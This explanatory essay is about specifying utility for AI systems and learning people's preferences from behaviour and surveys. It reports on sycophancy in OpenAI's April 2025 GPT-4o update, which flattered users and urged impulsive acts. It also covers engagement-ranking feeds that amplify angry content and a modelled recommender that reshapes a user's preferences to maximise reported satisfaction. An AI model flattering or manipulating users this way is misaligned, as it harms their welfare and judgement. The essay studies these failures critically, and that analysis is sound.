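# What the public wants from AI: specifying utility and combining many people's preferences

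## What does it mean to say that AI takes utility as given?

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that somebody prefers. Much of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on such a function. In the standard account, a system lists its possible actions, estimates the probability of each action's outcomes, and averages the utilities of those outcomes, weighted by probability. It then takes the action with the highest average, called the expected utility. This method works for chess programs, delivery routes and medical recommendations, provided that someone supplies the utilities.

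Supplying a utility function is hard for two reasons. First, it is difficult to tell what one person wants, because stated preferences (what people say they want when asked) often differ from revealed preferences (what an observer infers from what they choose, buy or click). Second, the wants of many people may not combine into one consistent goal. Economists and philosophers worked on both problems long before AI researchers had much reason to. The problems are more pressing for AI now because companies sell systems that recommend, advise and write for much of the public, and somebody has to decide what those systems should aim at.

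### Norvig's complaint

Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google and co-author of the field's best-known textbook, argues in *Utility in AI*, a talk of a few hundred words, that AI researchers have mostly skipped this question. He opens by dating the Rolling Stones song "You Can't Always Get What You Want" to 48 years earlier, which suggests he gave the talk in 2016 or 2017. Price (2016), in *Google's Peter Norvig Delivers Commencement Address to UC Berkeley School of Information*, records a speech he gave on 14 May 2016 whose title reverses the same lyric.

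Norvig says a market economy reliably gives people what they want but often fails to give them what they need. People need better healthcare, clean water, food security and action on climate change, but the best technologists give them Angry Birds, cat videos and disappearing photos of food because they want them. But he adds that these aren't the things people *really* want.

Norvig traces the gap to where researchers have spent their effort. Economics, game theory and AI all aim to maximise expected utility. Decades of work on "expected" produced statistics, probability theory and machine learning, and decades more on "maximising" produced the theory of algorithms, but researchers mostly left the utility unstated. So the public has no good tools for describing what it wants, and until it has them, he concludes, "the market will always choose poorly". He asks for a "utility science" to go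 with data science, for systems that protect the desires of the few as well as the many, and for algorithms whose payoffs include a sustainable future as well as a quick return.

The failures on his list don't all have the same cause, though. When someone loses an evening to cat videos and regrets it, the product's estimate of what they wanted was wrong. Villagers without clean water know what they want and could say so, but they lack the money to make a market respond. With climate change, each buyer of petrol passes most of the damage on to other people. Better tools for describing wants would help with the videos, but they would do much less for the water unless the descriptions reached and influenced whoever decides what gets built.

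Norvig would probably grant some of this. According to Foresight Institute's *AI*, an undated summary of another of his talks, he thinks critics of utility maximisation tend to ignore externalities (costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction), and that a broader view of utility tends to resolve the paradoxes. He disputes what goes into the utility function but doesn't object to maximising one.

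In an October 2021 interview (Stanford HAI's *Peter Norvig*, 2021), Norvig said that the interesting questions used to be about which algorithm optimises best, and that the pressing ones now are what to optimise, whose interests that serves and who gets left out. He was still asking these questions in a later keynote, according to an attendee's account (Sandbox Labs AI's *Embracing Human-Centered AI*, 2025).

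### What the theorem guarantees

Why think that one number per outcome could capture what a person wants? The usual answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from preferences alone. Someone weakly prefers A to B if they find A at least as desirable as B. They are indifferent if they weakly prefer each to the other, and they strictly prefer A if they weakly prefer A to B and not B to A. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The theorem has four axioms about preferences over lotteries:

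- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if they weakly prefer A to B and B to C, they weakly prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if they strictly prefer A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if they weakly prefer A to B, they also weakly prefer a lottery containing A to the same lottery with B in A's place.

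Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, give the reasoning behind them. Completeness holds because an agent has to act, and in acting it ranks its options whether it means to or not. The case for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each improvement. A trader can lead them round the circle as often as he likes and take a payment each time. (Poole and Mackworth list six axioms. The extra two say that a bigger chance of a better outcome is better, and that a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the single lottery it boils down to. The four-axiom version derives the first and builds the second into the definition of a lottery.)

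Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks lotteries as if by expected utility. There is a function u such that they weakly prefer A to B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. A lottery with probability p of A and 1 − p of B therefore has utility p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

The proof also gives a way to find u. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because a·u + b describes the same preferences as u for any positive a and any b. So the theorem fixes utility only up to scale and zero point, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

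Real people violate these axioms, especially independence. Maurice Allais presented the best-known case in 1953. Given a choice between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Given a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people take the chance at $5 million. No utility function fits both choices. The first choice requires 0.11·u($1m) to be greater than 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Whether people are making mistakes or the axiom is too strict, a system that infers a utility function from their choices is fitting a model that some of the data contradict.

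Preferences can satisfy the axioms without being good. Poole and Mackworth imagine Chris, who has $29, badly wants a $30 toy, would also like a $20 toy, and otherwise cares little about money. Chris would accept a coin toss that wins $1 or loses $9, because $30 buys the first toy and $20 still buys the second. This choice is rational in the theorem's sense, and so is preferring a year of cat videos to a cure for malaria.

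The theorem also doesn't make different people's utilities comparable, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit. If all of Ann's utilities are multiplied by 100, she makes the same choices, but the sum of her utilities and Ben's now ranks outcomes as Ann does in almost every case. An interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from an outcome than another loses, needs a basis other than the theorem.

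### Two videos

A small example shows how much the unstated part can matter. Suppose a service can recommend one of two videos. People watch video A with probability 0.8 and regret 60% of those viewings. They watch video B with probability 0.5 and regret 10%. If a viewing without regret has value 1, no viewing has value 0, and a regretted viewing has value r, the expected utility of A is 0.32 + 0.48r and that of B is 0.45 + 0.05r.

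| Value of a regretted viewing (r) | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every viewing counts the same) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.40 |

A is the better choice only if a regretted viewing is worth more than about 0.30 of a good one. The probabilities are the same in every row, so better prediction would not have revealed the problem. A team that optimises for views has chosen r = 1, probably without discussing it.

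The −1 in the last row means that the viewer would be indifferent between skipping the video and tossing a coin between a good viewing and a regretted one. A service could ask people about that choice, so the number needn't be arbitrary. The service could also vary the disputed number, as the table does, and see when the decision changes. Poole and Mackworth call this sensitivity analysis and recommend it for public decisions in particular, since people can inspect and argue about explicit utilities.

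With two videos the damage is small, but it grows with the power of the search. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author, explains why in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables in its world will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the solution may be very bad. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Here the objective leaves out regret, so nothing stops a search through millions of videos for the most-watched one from choosing the most regretted.

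### Where the habit comes from

AI inherited this habit from economics, along with the mathematics. Lionel Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means to reach their ends, and held that economics is neutral between those ends. George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person, and explain changes in behaviour by prices and incomes. Their reason was that any change in behaviour can be explained by saying that tastes changed.

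There's a decent case for doing the same in AI. A planning algorithm that works for every utility function is more useful than one that works only for its inventor's, and a researcher who lets users choose the goals doesn't impose any. *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, an entry by Vladimir_Nesov and Zack_M_Davis in the wiki of the rationalist forum LessWrong, states the principle strongly. It says that decision theory helps you win but doesn't specify what counts as winning. It allows an exception for cases where what you thought you wanted wasn't what you actually wanted. That exception is large, and it covers Norvig's whole point about cat videos.

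The way AI is taught keeps up the habit of taking utility as given. *Utilities and rationality*, a set of slides from an autumn 2025 AI course at the University of Central Florida, leaves the choice of utility function "up to the agent" and lists suggestions ranging from scientific discovery to number of followers. Norvig told Stanford HAI that AI teachers typically give students a dataset and a ready-made objective, so students come to see the job as maximising it, whereas professionals on real projects have to define the objective themselves.

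In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), warned in *Science* that people who build a machine they can't easily interrupt once it has started had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the purpose they really desire. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI start from the same concern. *AI Alignment*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first derives utility functions from coherent decisions and then considers the task of filling a cauldron, an example taken from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice.

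### A machine that isn't sure what you want

Earlier editions of *Artificial Intelligence*, Norvig's textbook with Russell, judged an agent against a performance measure that its designer had fixed. The fourth edition (Russell and Norvig, 2020) generalised this definition so that the agent may be uncertain about the true objectives of the humans on whose behalf it operates. A fixed, known objective is now the special case in which the uncertainty is zero.

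The change follows a proposal that Russell made at length in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* summarises it, designers should stop building goals into computers and instead program them to work out our goals by observing our behaviour. The machine's task is still to satisfy human preferences, but its initial estimate of them is uncertain, and it uses people's behaviour as evidence of what they are.

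The two videos show why the uncertainty is useful. Suppose the recommender gives equal probability to r = 1 and r = −1. A then has an expected utility of 0.32 and B has 0.45, so it should recommend B. But if it can first ask the viewer how much they mind regretted viewings, it will recommend A in one case (0.80) and B in the other (0.40), for an average of 0.60. Asking raises expected utility by 0.15, about a seventh of the value of a good viewing. A recommender certain of its objective would gain nothing by asking. For the same reason, an uncertain machine has reason to accept correction, or to let someone switch it off, as long as it expects the person to know something about the objective that it doesn't.

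This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that a good viewing is worth the same under both hypotheses, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides no common scale for two candidate utility functions, just as it provides none for two people. The second, which is the more practical concern, is that behaviour is good evidence of what people want. Behaviour includes the clicks that Norvig complained about, and a machine needs an account of when people's choices mislead, because if it takes every click as a sincere report of what someone wants, it will become confident in the wrong answer.

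The new definition leaves open which "human(s)" it refers to, and uncertainty about an objective doesn't settle whose objective it is. In an example from Poole and Mackworth, a company sells a diagnostic program to a doctor. The program's advice might reflect the values of the patient, the doctor, the company, society or whoever pays the bill.

### How real was the neglect?

AI researchers had made a similar complaint some 25 years before Norvig's talk. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) observed that many people had proposed formal accounts of belief, but that the problem of characterising rational desires had "attracted little attention".

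Outside AI, and at its edges, decision analysts had been writing down utility functions for real clients for decades. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the classic manual on how to do this when an outcome has several features that must be traded off against each other. The basic procedure for elicitation, or finding out what people want, is the gamble from the theorem's proof. If someone would pay at most $50 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of instant death, then on a scale with death at 0 and no change at 1, being $50 poorer has a utility of 0.999999.

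The work of eliciting a utility function grows quickly with the number of features. In the simplest model, which is additive, the analyst scores each feature separately, gives it a weight and adds up the results. This fails whenever features interact, as an example from Poole and Mackworth shows. A traveller values having both a flight and a hotel room for the same day at 100, the flight alone at 0, the room alone at 10 and neither at 20. Adding the flight gains 90 points if there's a room and loses 20 if there isn't, so the flight has no single value. A table that allows for every interaction among 20 yes-or-no features has over a million entries. No one will answer that many questions, so much of the research on preference elicitation looks for ways to ask fewer. That research was large enough by the mid-2000s to have its own survey papers.

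Health economists use an explicit utility, the quality-adjusted life year, at national scale. It counts a year of healthy life as 1 and death as 0, and scores other states of health relative to those two. Many countries use the cost of gaining one quality-adjusted life year to decide which treatments to fund with limited money. In the slides for *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.4*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) ask whether the measure implies that blind people matter less if blindness lowers the score. This is an obvious and serious objection, and people can raise it because the score is published.

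In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. Many rewards explain any given behaviour equally well, including a reward of zero everywhere, so inverse reinforcement learning always needs a further assumption to choose between them.

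So Norvig's claim that "we haven't developed the tools" holds up much better as he put it, about tools for *the public*. It would be too strong if it meant that nobody had worked on utility. Decision analysis suits a patient client with one decision to make, and inverse reinforcement learning suits an observer with a good model of the person observed. Neither lets a few million people tell a company what its product should be for. In *What do we want from AI?*, Robert Fisher of the University of Edinburgh makes the related complaint that most recent writing on AI's direction is about what we do *not* want, and he offers 18 goals to redress the balance. But that is one computer scientist's list, and the public would still need a way to amend it.

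Mainstream practice changed with language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that human raters prefer. The raters compare responses, and their comparisons train a second model, the reward model, whose scores serve as the objective. Engineers thus estimate part of the utility function from people's answers, and they collect those answers on a large scale. The answers are still narrow, because raters judge which of two texts is better when they read them. That is closer to a click than to a considered view, a month later, of whether the advice was any good.

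The other change is the model rulebook, a written statement of how a model should behave. Anthropic has published a constitution for its model Claude since 2023, and OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. As of 2026, the leading developers now state the aim, and outsiders can cite a company's own rules when they criticize it. This is substantial progress on Poole and Mackworth's test of openness to scrutiny.

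A rulebook is prose, with priorities, exceptions and appeals to judgement, rather than a utility function. It gives no exchange rate between, say, a user's autonomy and a user's welfare. No ordinary utility function can represent an absolute prohibition, because if no benefit can outweigh the smallest chance of a breach, the theorem's continuity axiom fails. Some people will prefer rulebooks for that reason. But without a utility function, nobody can change one number and see which decisions flip, as they can with the table of videos. The companies also write the rulebooks themselves, whatever consultation they do first. The rulebooks cover chatbots and the agents built on them, but not the games and video feeds that Norvig was complaining about.

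## Do people's choices and answers show what they want?

An observer can estimate a person's utility function by watching what they do or asking what they want. Economists have mostly preferred to watch. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on purchases alone. On this view, someone who buys apples when they could have afforded pears shows that they prefer apples. The idea is attractive because a purchase costs the buyer money, while saying what they want does not. Clicks take almost no effort, but engineers who build recommender systems and chatbots have billions of clicks, viewing times and ratings, and they often interpret them as Samuelson interpreted purchases.

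### What a purchase leaves out

What people buy depends on how much money they have as well as what they want. Suppose one household would pay up to $3 for a bottle of cold water to save a walk to the kitchen, while another, living on $2 a day, would pay up to 50 cents for its only safe drinking water. Both households are choosing sensibly, but a seller who uses these amounts to measure desire will wrongly conclude that the first wants water six times as much as the second.

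Purchases show even less about people's desire for goods that nobody can buy alone. Suppose 500 households live along a polluted river that would cost $50,000 to clean, and each would gladly give $200 to have it clean. Together they value the clean river at $100,000, twice the cost of cleaning it. But one household's $200 isn't enough to clean the river, and if the other 499 pay, the last household gets the clean river for free. Each may therefore pay nothing, and an observer who looks only at purchases would estimate the demand for a clean river at zero. This problem explains much of Norvig's complaint about markets, and it's a good argument for asking people what they want, since a survey or a ballot could detect wants that purchases don't show.

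Impulse is a different problem. It separates what a person chooses from what they want even when money doesn't come into it.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

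Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item but gives up W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested, and a probability p that the impulsive self takes the next item before the reflective self can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content.

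A session then has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but the impulsive self holds them for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. Adding the phases together gives

- expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

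The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if the expected welfare is negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Users consume each extra item here during the phase in which they would rather have left. A platform that adjusts moreishness to get the longest sessions will settle at the point where a visit is worth exactly as much to the user as no visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for any starting values, as long as only moreishness varies. Any more moreishness would make the user quit, so the person with the longest sessions may suddenly delete their account.

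Suppose instead that the platform had made its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.95 and leaving p at 0. Sessions would again average 20 items, so a platform that measured only session length couldn't distinguish the two cases, even though the user's welfare would now be 20 rather than 0.

Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, welfare in this example is highest when p is about 0.68. Up to that point, longer sessions go with higher welfare. Session length keeps rising until p is about 0.95, by which point welfare has fallen back to zero.

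The platform in the model sells no adverts and is trying to make its users happy. The damage comes entirely from treating engagement as a measure of welfare, so changing the company's incentives wouldn't be enough to fix it. But the model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. When people say they would rather be reading Tolstoy, they are sometimes expressing a considered preference and sometimes only guilt, and the formulas don't distinguish between the two. The model also assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them. If they are too hopeful, they will keep coming back to an app that leaves them worse off.

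Even so, return visits should be better evidence of what people want than time spent, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to come back.

### Twitter's ranking algorithm

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying to tweets, retweeting them or lingering on them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

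Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it picked were much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its picks in general expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter had already found in internal experiments that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. So for politics, at least, the algorithm seems to have chosen tweets that held users' attention but that they said they'd rather not see. The effect is modest, and users mostly had no complaint about what the algorithm picked.

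Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by their answers about what they wanted to read. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party and about as much as before towards the opposing one, so it may also have been more one-sided.

These results may not generalise far. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and twenty tweets are a small pool to re-rank, especially when engagement had selected half of them. The audit also covered only a short period. If writers learn to produce whatever the algorithm rewards, its effect will eventually appear in the chronological feed too, and comparing the two feeds will miss it.

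### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

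Users' reactions also influenced the decision to launch. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call". The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday night the company was changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

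This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but it hasn't been shown that they caused the problem. The evidence about the launch decision is firmer. Users' first reactions favoured a model that OpenAI decided within days was bad for them.

Someone who trusts revealed preference could object that OpenAI overruled its customers. Its rulebook, the Model Spec, discourages sycophancy, and the company put that ahead of the ratings. OpenAI's defence in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That's plausible, but checking it would require figures on what the test users thought of the model a few weeks later, and OpenAI's longer account gives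 none.

Later experiments suggest that those users weren't unusual. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected from random picking.

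In the second experiment, people who picked the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Many of them may have wanted company more than advice, so their choice doesn't simply show that flattery fooled them about quality. A single rating can't separate the desire for company from the desire for advice. The difference matters when someone needs a correct answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that sycophantic help can mislead people who are trying to solve a problem.

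These conversations were short, though, and the participants had signed up for a study. Researchers would need long-term usage data to know whether people still prefer the agreeable assistant after months of relying on it, and the companies hold most of that data.

### Answers that depend on the question

If behaviour misleads, the obvious remedy is to ask people. Psychologists have known since at least 1971 that this has problems of its own. In that year Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets like this one:

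- Safe bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

The two bets' average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. When people chose between the bets, many took the safe one. But when the same people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often asked more for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had produced the effect. In 1979 they tried to eliminate it by using real money and taking other precautions, but it persisted.

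The usual explanation is that prices are in dollars, so people asked for a price start from the $16, while a choice draws more attention to the odds. If the same happens when people judge text, a developer who collects side-by-side choices and one who collects scores out of 100 could learn opposite rankings from the same people.

These answers also leave a person open to a money pump. Suppose someone values the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3.80, whether buying or selling, but prefers the safe bet when choosing between the two. A trader sells them the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, which they prefer, and buys the safe bet back for $3.80. The person now has no bet and $1.20 less than they started with, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

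One reply to the money-pump argument, made by the philosopher Frederic Schick in 1986, is that a person who sees what the trader is doing can refuse the next swap. Wlodek Rabinowicz answered with a sequence of offers in which even someone who reasons backwards from the last offer ends up paying, although this only works if the trader keeps making offers after being refused. Real people do seem to learn. When the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran money pumps on participants in a 1990 experiment, preference reversals largely disappeared after people had lost money a few times. But this doesn't show that the consistent preferences people ended up with were their real ones from the start.

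The philosopher John Broome discussed another reply, which is that an apparent circle may come from describing the options too coarsely. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. Staying at home after turning down a climb is arguably a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. If so, Maurice's preferences contain no circle. But if anyone could explain away any circle like this, transitivity would rule nothing out. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if the difference is a good reason to prefer one to the other. Applying this rule requires a judgement about which reasons are good, and people's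 choices alone don't provide that judgement.

The money pump shows at most that a person should give up one of the preferences in the circle, but not which one. Many systems that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't identify it either. The model gives each option a score and sets the log-odds of choosing A over B equal to the difference between their scores. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. The scores that fit best are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would for someone who was indifferent between the options.

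People's answers can change even when the type of question stays the same. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between the same two programmes, but described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option.

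The wording may explain part of the effect. People can take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions aren't equivalent. When a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment in the 2010s, they still found the effect, but it was about half its original size.

Slovic drew a more radical conclusion from findings like these in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*. He argued that people often don't have a ready-made ranking to report, so they put one together when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. Tversky and Richard Thaler had compared this to the baseball umpire who says balls and strikes "ain't nothing till I call them".

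### Asking the same person twice

A simple test of Slovic's view is to ask the same person the same question again. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two existing datasets of human ratings of the kind used in RLHF. In one of them, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a rater gave an identical exchange with a chatbot scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, presumably because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

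Of the 44 inconsistent cases, Ghafouri and colleagues judged 57% to be non-attitudes, where the rater had no preference to report, and 32% to be constructed preferences. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. In 16.7% of cases where the same person rated two differently worded requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded version.

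These errors may matter because they don't seem to cancel out. The less consistent raters in PluriHarms also judged requests to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Part of this link could arise because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

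*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller test that used plain comparisons. People saw the same pair of chatbot answers in two sessions, and in 68% of 75 comparisons they preferred the same answer both times. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" judgements, which is sensible but leaves the models untested on close calls.

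People might be careless about chatbot answers because nothing depends on them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants a question that is hard to take lightly, which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases were repeated across sessions, with the patients and their features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The two studies were small, with 19 and 52 people in the analysis.

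People gave the same answer about 99% of the time in the easy cases, but changed their answers roughly 10 to 18% of the time in the controversial ones. In one controversial case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. (The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work.) Participants chose A 53% of the time, and the average participant gave their own more common answer 86% of the time. Tossing a coin at each of twenty showings would give an average of about 59% on that measure, so participants weren't guessing. But only 5 of the 52 were perfectly consistent across all six cases.

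People don't seem to have changed their answers because they were rushing. They took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the case just described). Answers were least stable when the two patients scored nearly the same on the priorities that the researchers had estimated for each person. This is a problem for modeling a person's values, because close cases are also the most informative about how that person trades one consideration off against another.

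Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible cases, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could be estimation error, because models trained on a perfectly consistent artificial rule agreed only 89% of the time. The small gap between 80% and 73% therefore doesn't show that people agree with themselves barely more than with strangers.

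*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by several of the same researchers, analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20% of the time, more often in the harder cases. Models that learned from the least stable participants made more mistakes in predicting their answers, by 16 percentage points for one common type of model.

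Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants could have been getting tired, in which case a designer should trust their early answers, or working out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. A designer can't tell which from the choices alone, but interviews can sometimes settle it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), when the interviewer asked for their reasons, some people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count, and these changes look more like the result of thinking than random variation.

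### What to do with an inconsistent answer

People who give inconsistent answers may have a settled preference and have made a mistake, or they may have no settled preference. Their preference may also have changed between answers, possibly because of the system being used to learn it. Each possibility calls for a different method of eliciting preferences.

If the inconsistency is noise, researchers can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Someone who gives their true answer 86% of the time will give it in at least two out of three tries about 95% of the time, and in at least three out of five about 98% of the time, if their errors are independent. Researchers can save effort by repeating only the hard questions. They should also offer "no preference" as an answer, because a person who is indifferent between two patients may pick a different one each time without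 having changed their mind.

If a person has no settled preference, repeating a question mostly measures the effect of its wording more precisely. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the question in several wordings and orders, and on different days, before treating the answer as a preference. They would discard answers that reflect no preference, such as scores for a greeting, and treat constructed preferences as weak evidence. A person who picks A in 75% of contexts does lean towards A, and a developer can defensibly train on that. These checks test for consistency, so they won't catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

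If a question helps to create the preference, no neutral question exists, and whoever designs the questionnaire has some influence over the result. Averaging over wordings only partly avoids this problem. The designer can't justify the procedure just by calling it accurate when people had no preference beforehand for it to measure. The designer has to defend the procedure itself, including what information people get, how long they have, and whether they must give reasons.

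The possibility that the system itself changes the preference is the most troubling, because more data can make things worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones, so after three exposures the total is +100. A system that maximises the total satisfaction Bob reports over time will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

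Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead, and find something wrong with each:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Early views become locked in, even if the person would have outgrown them |
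| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone to do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |
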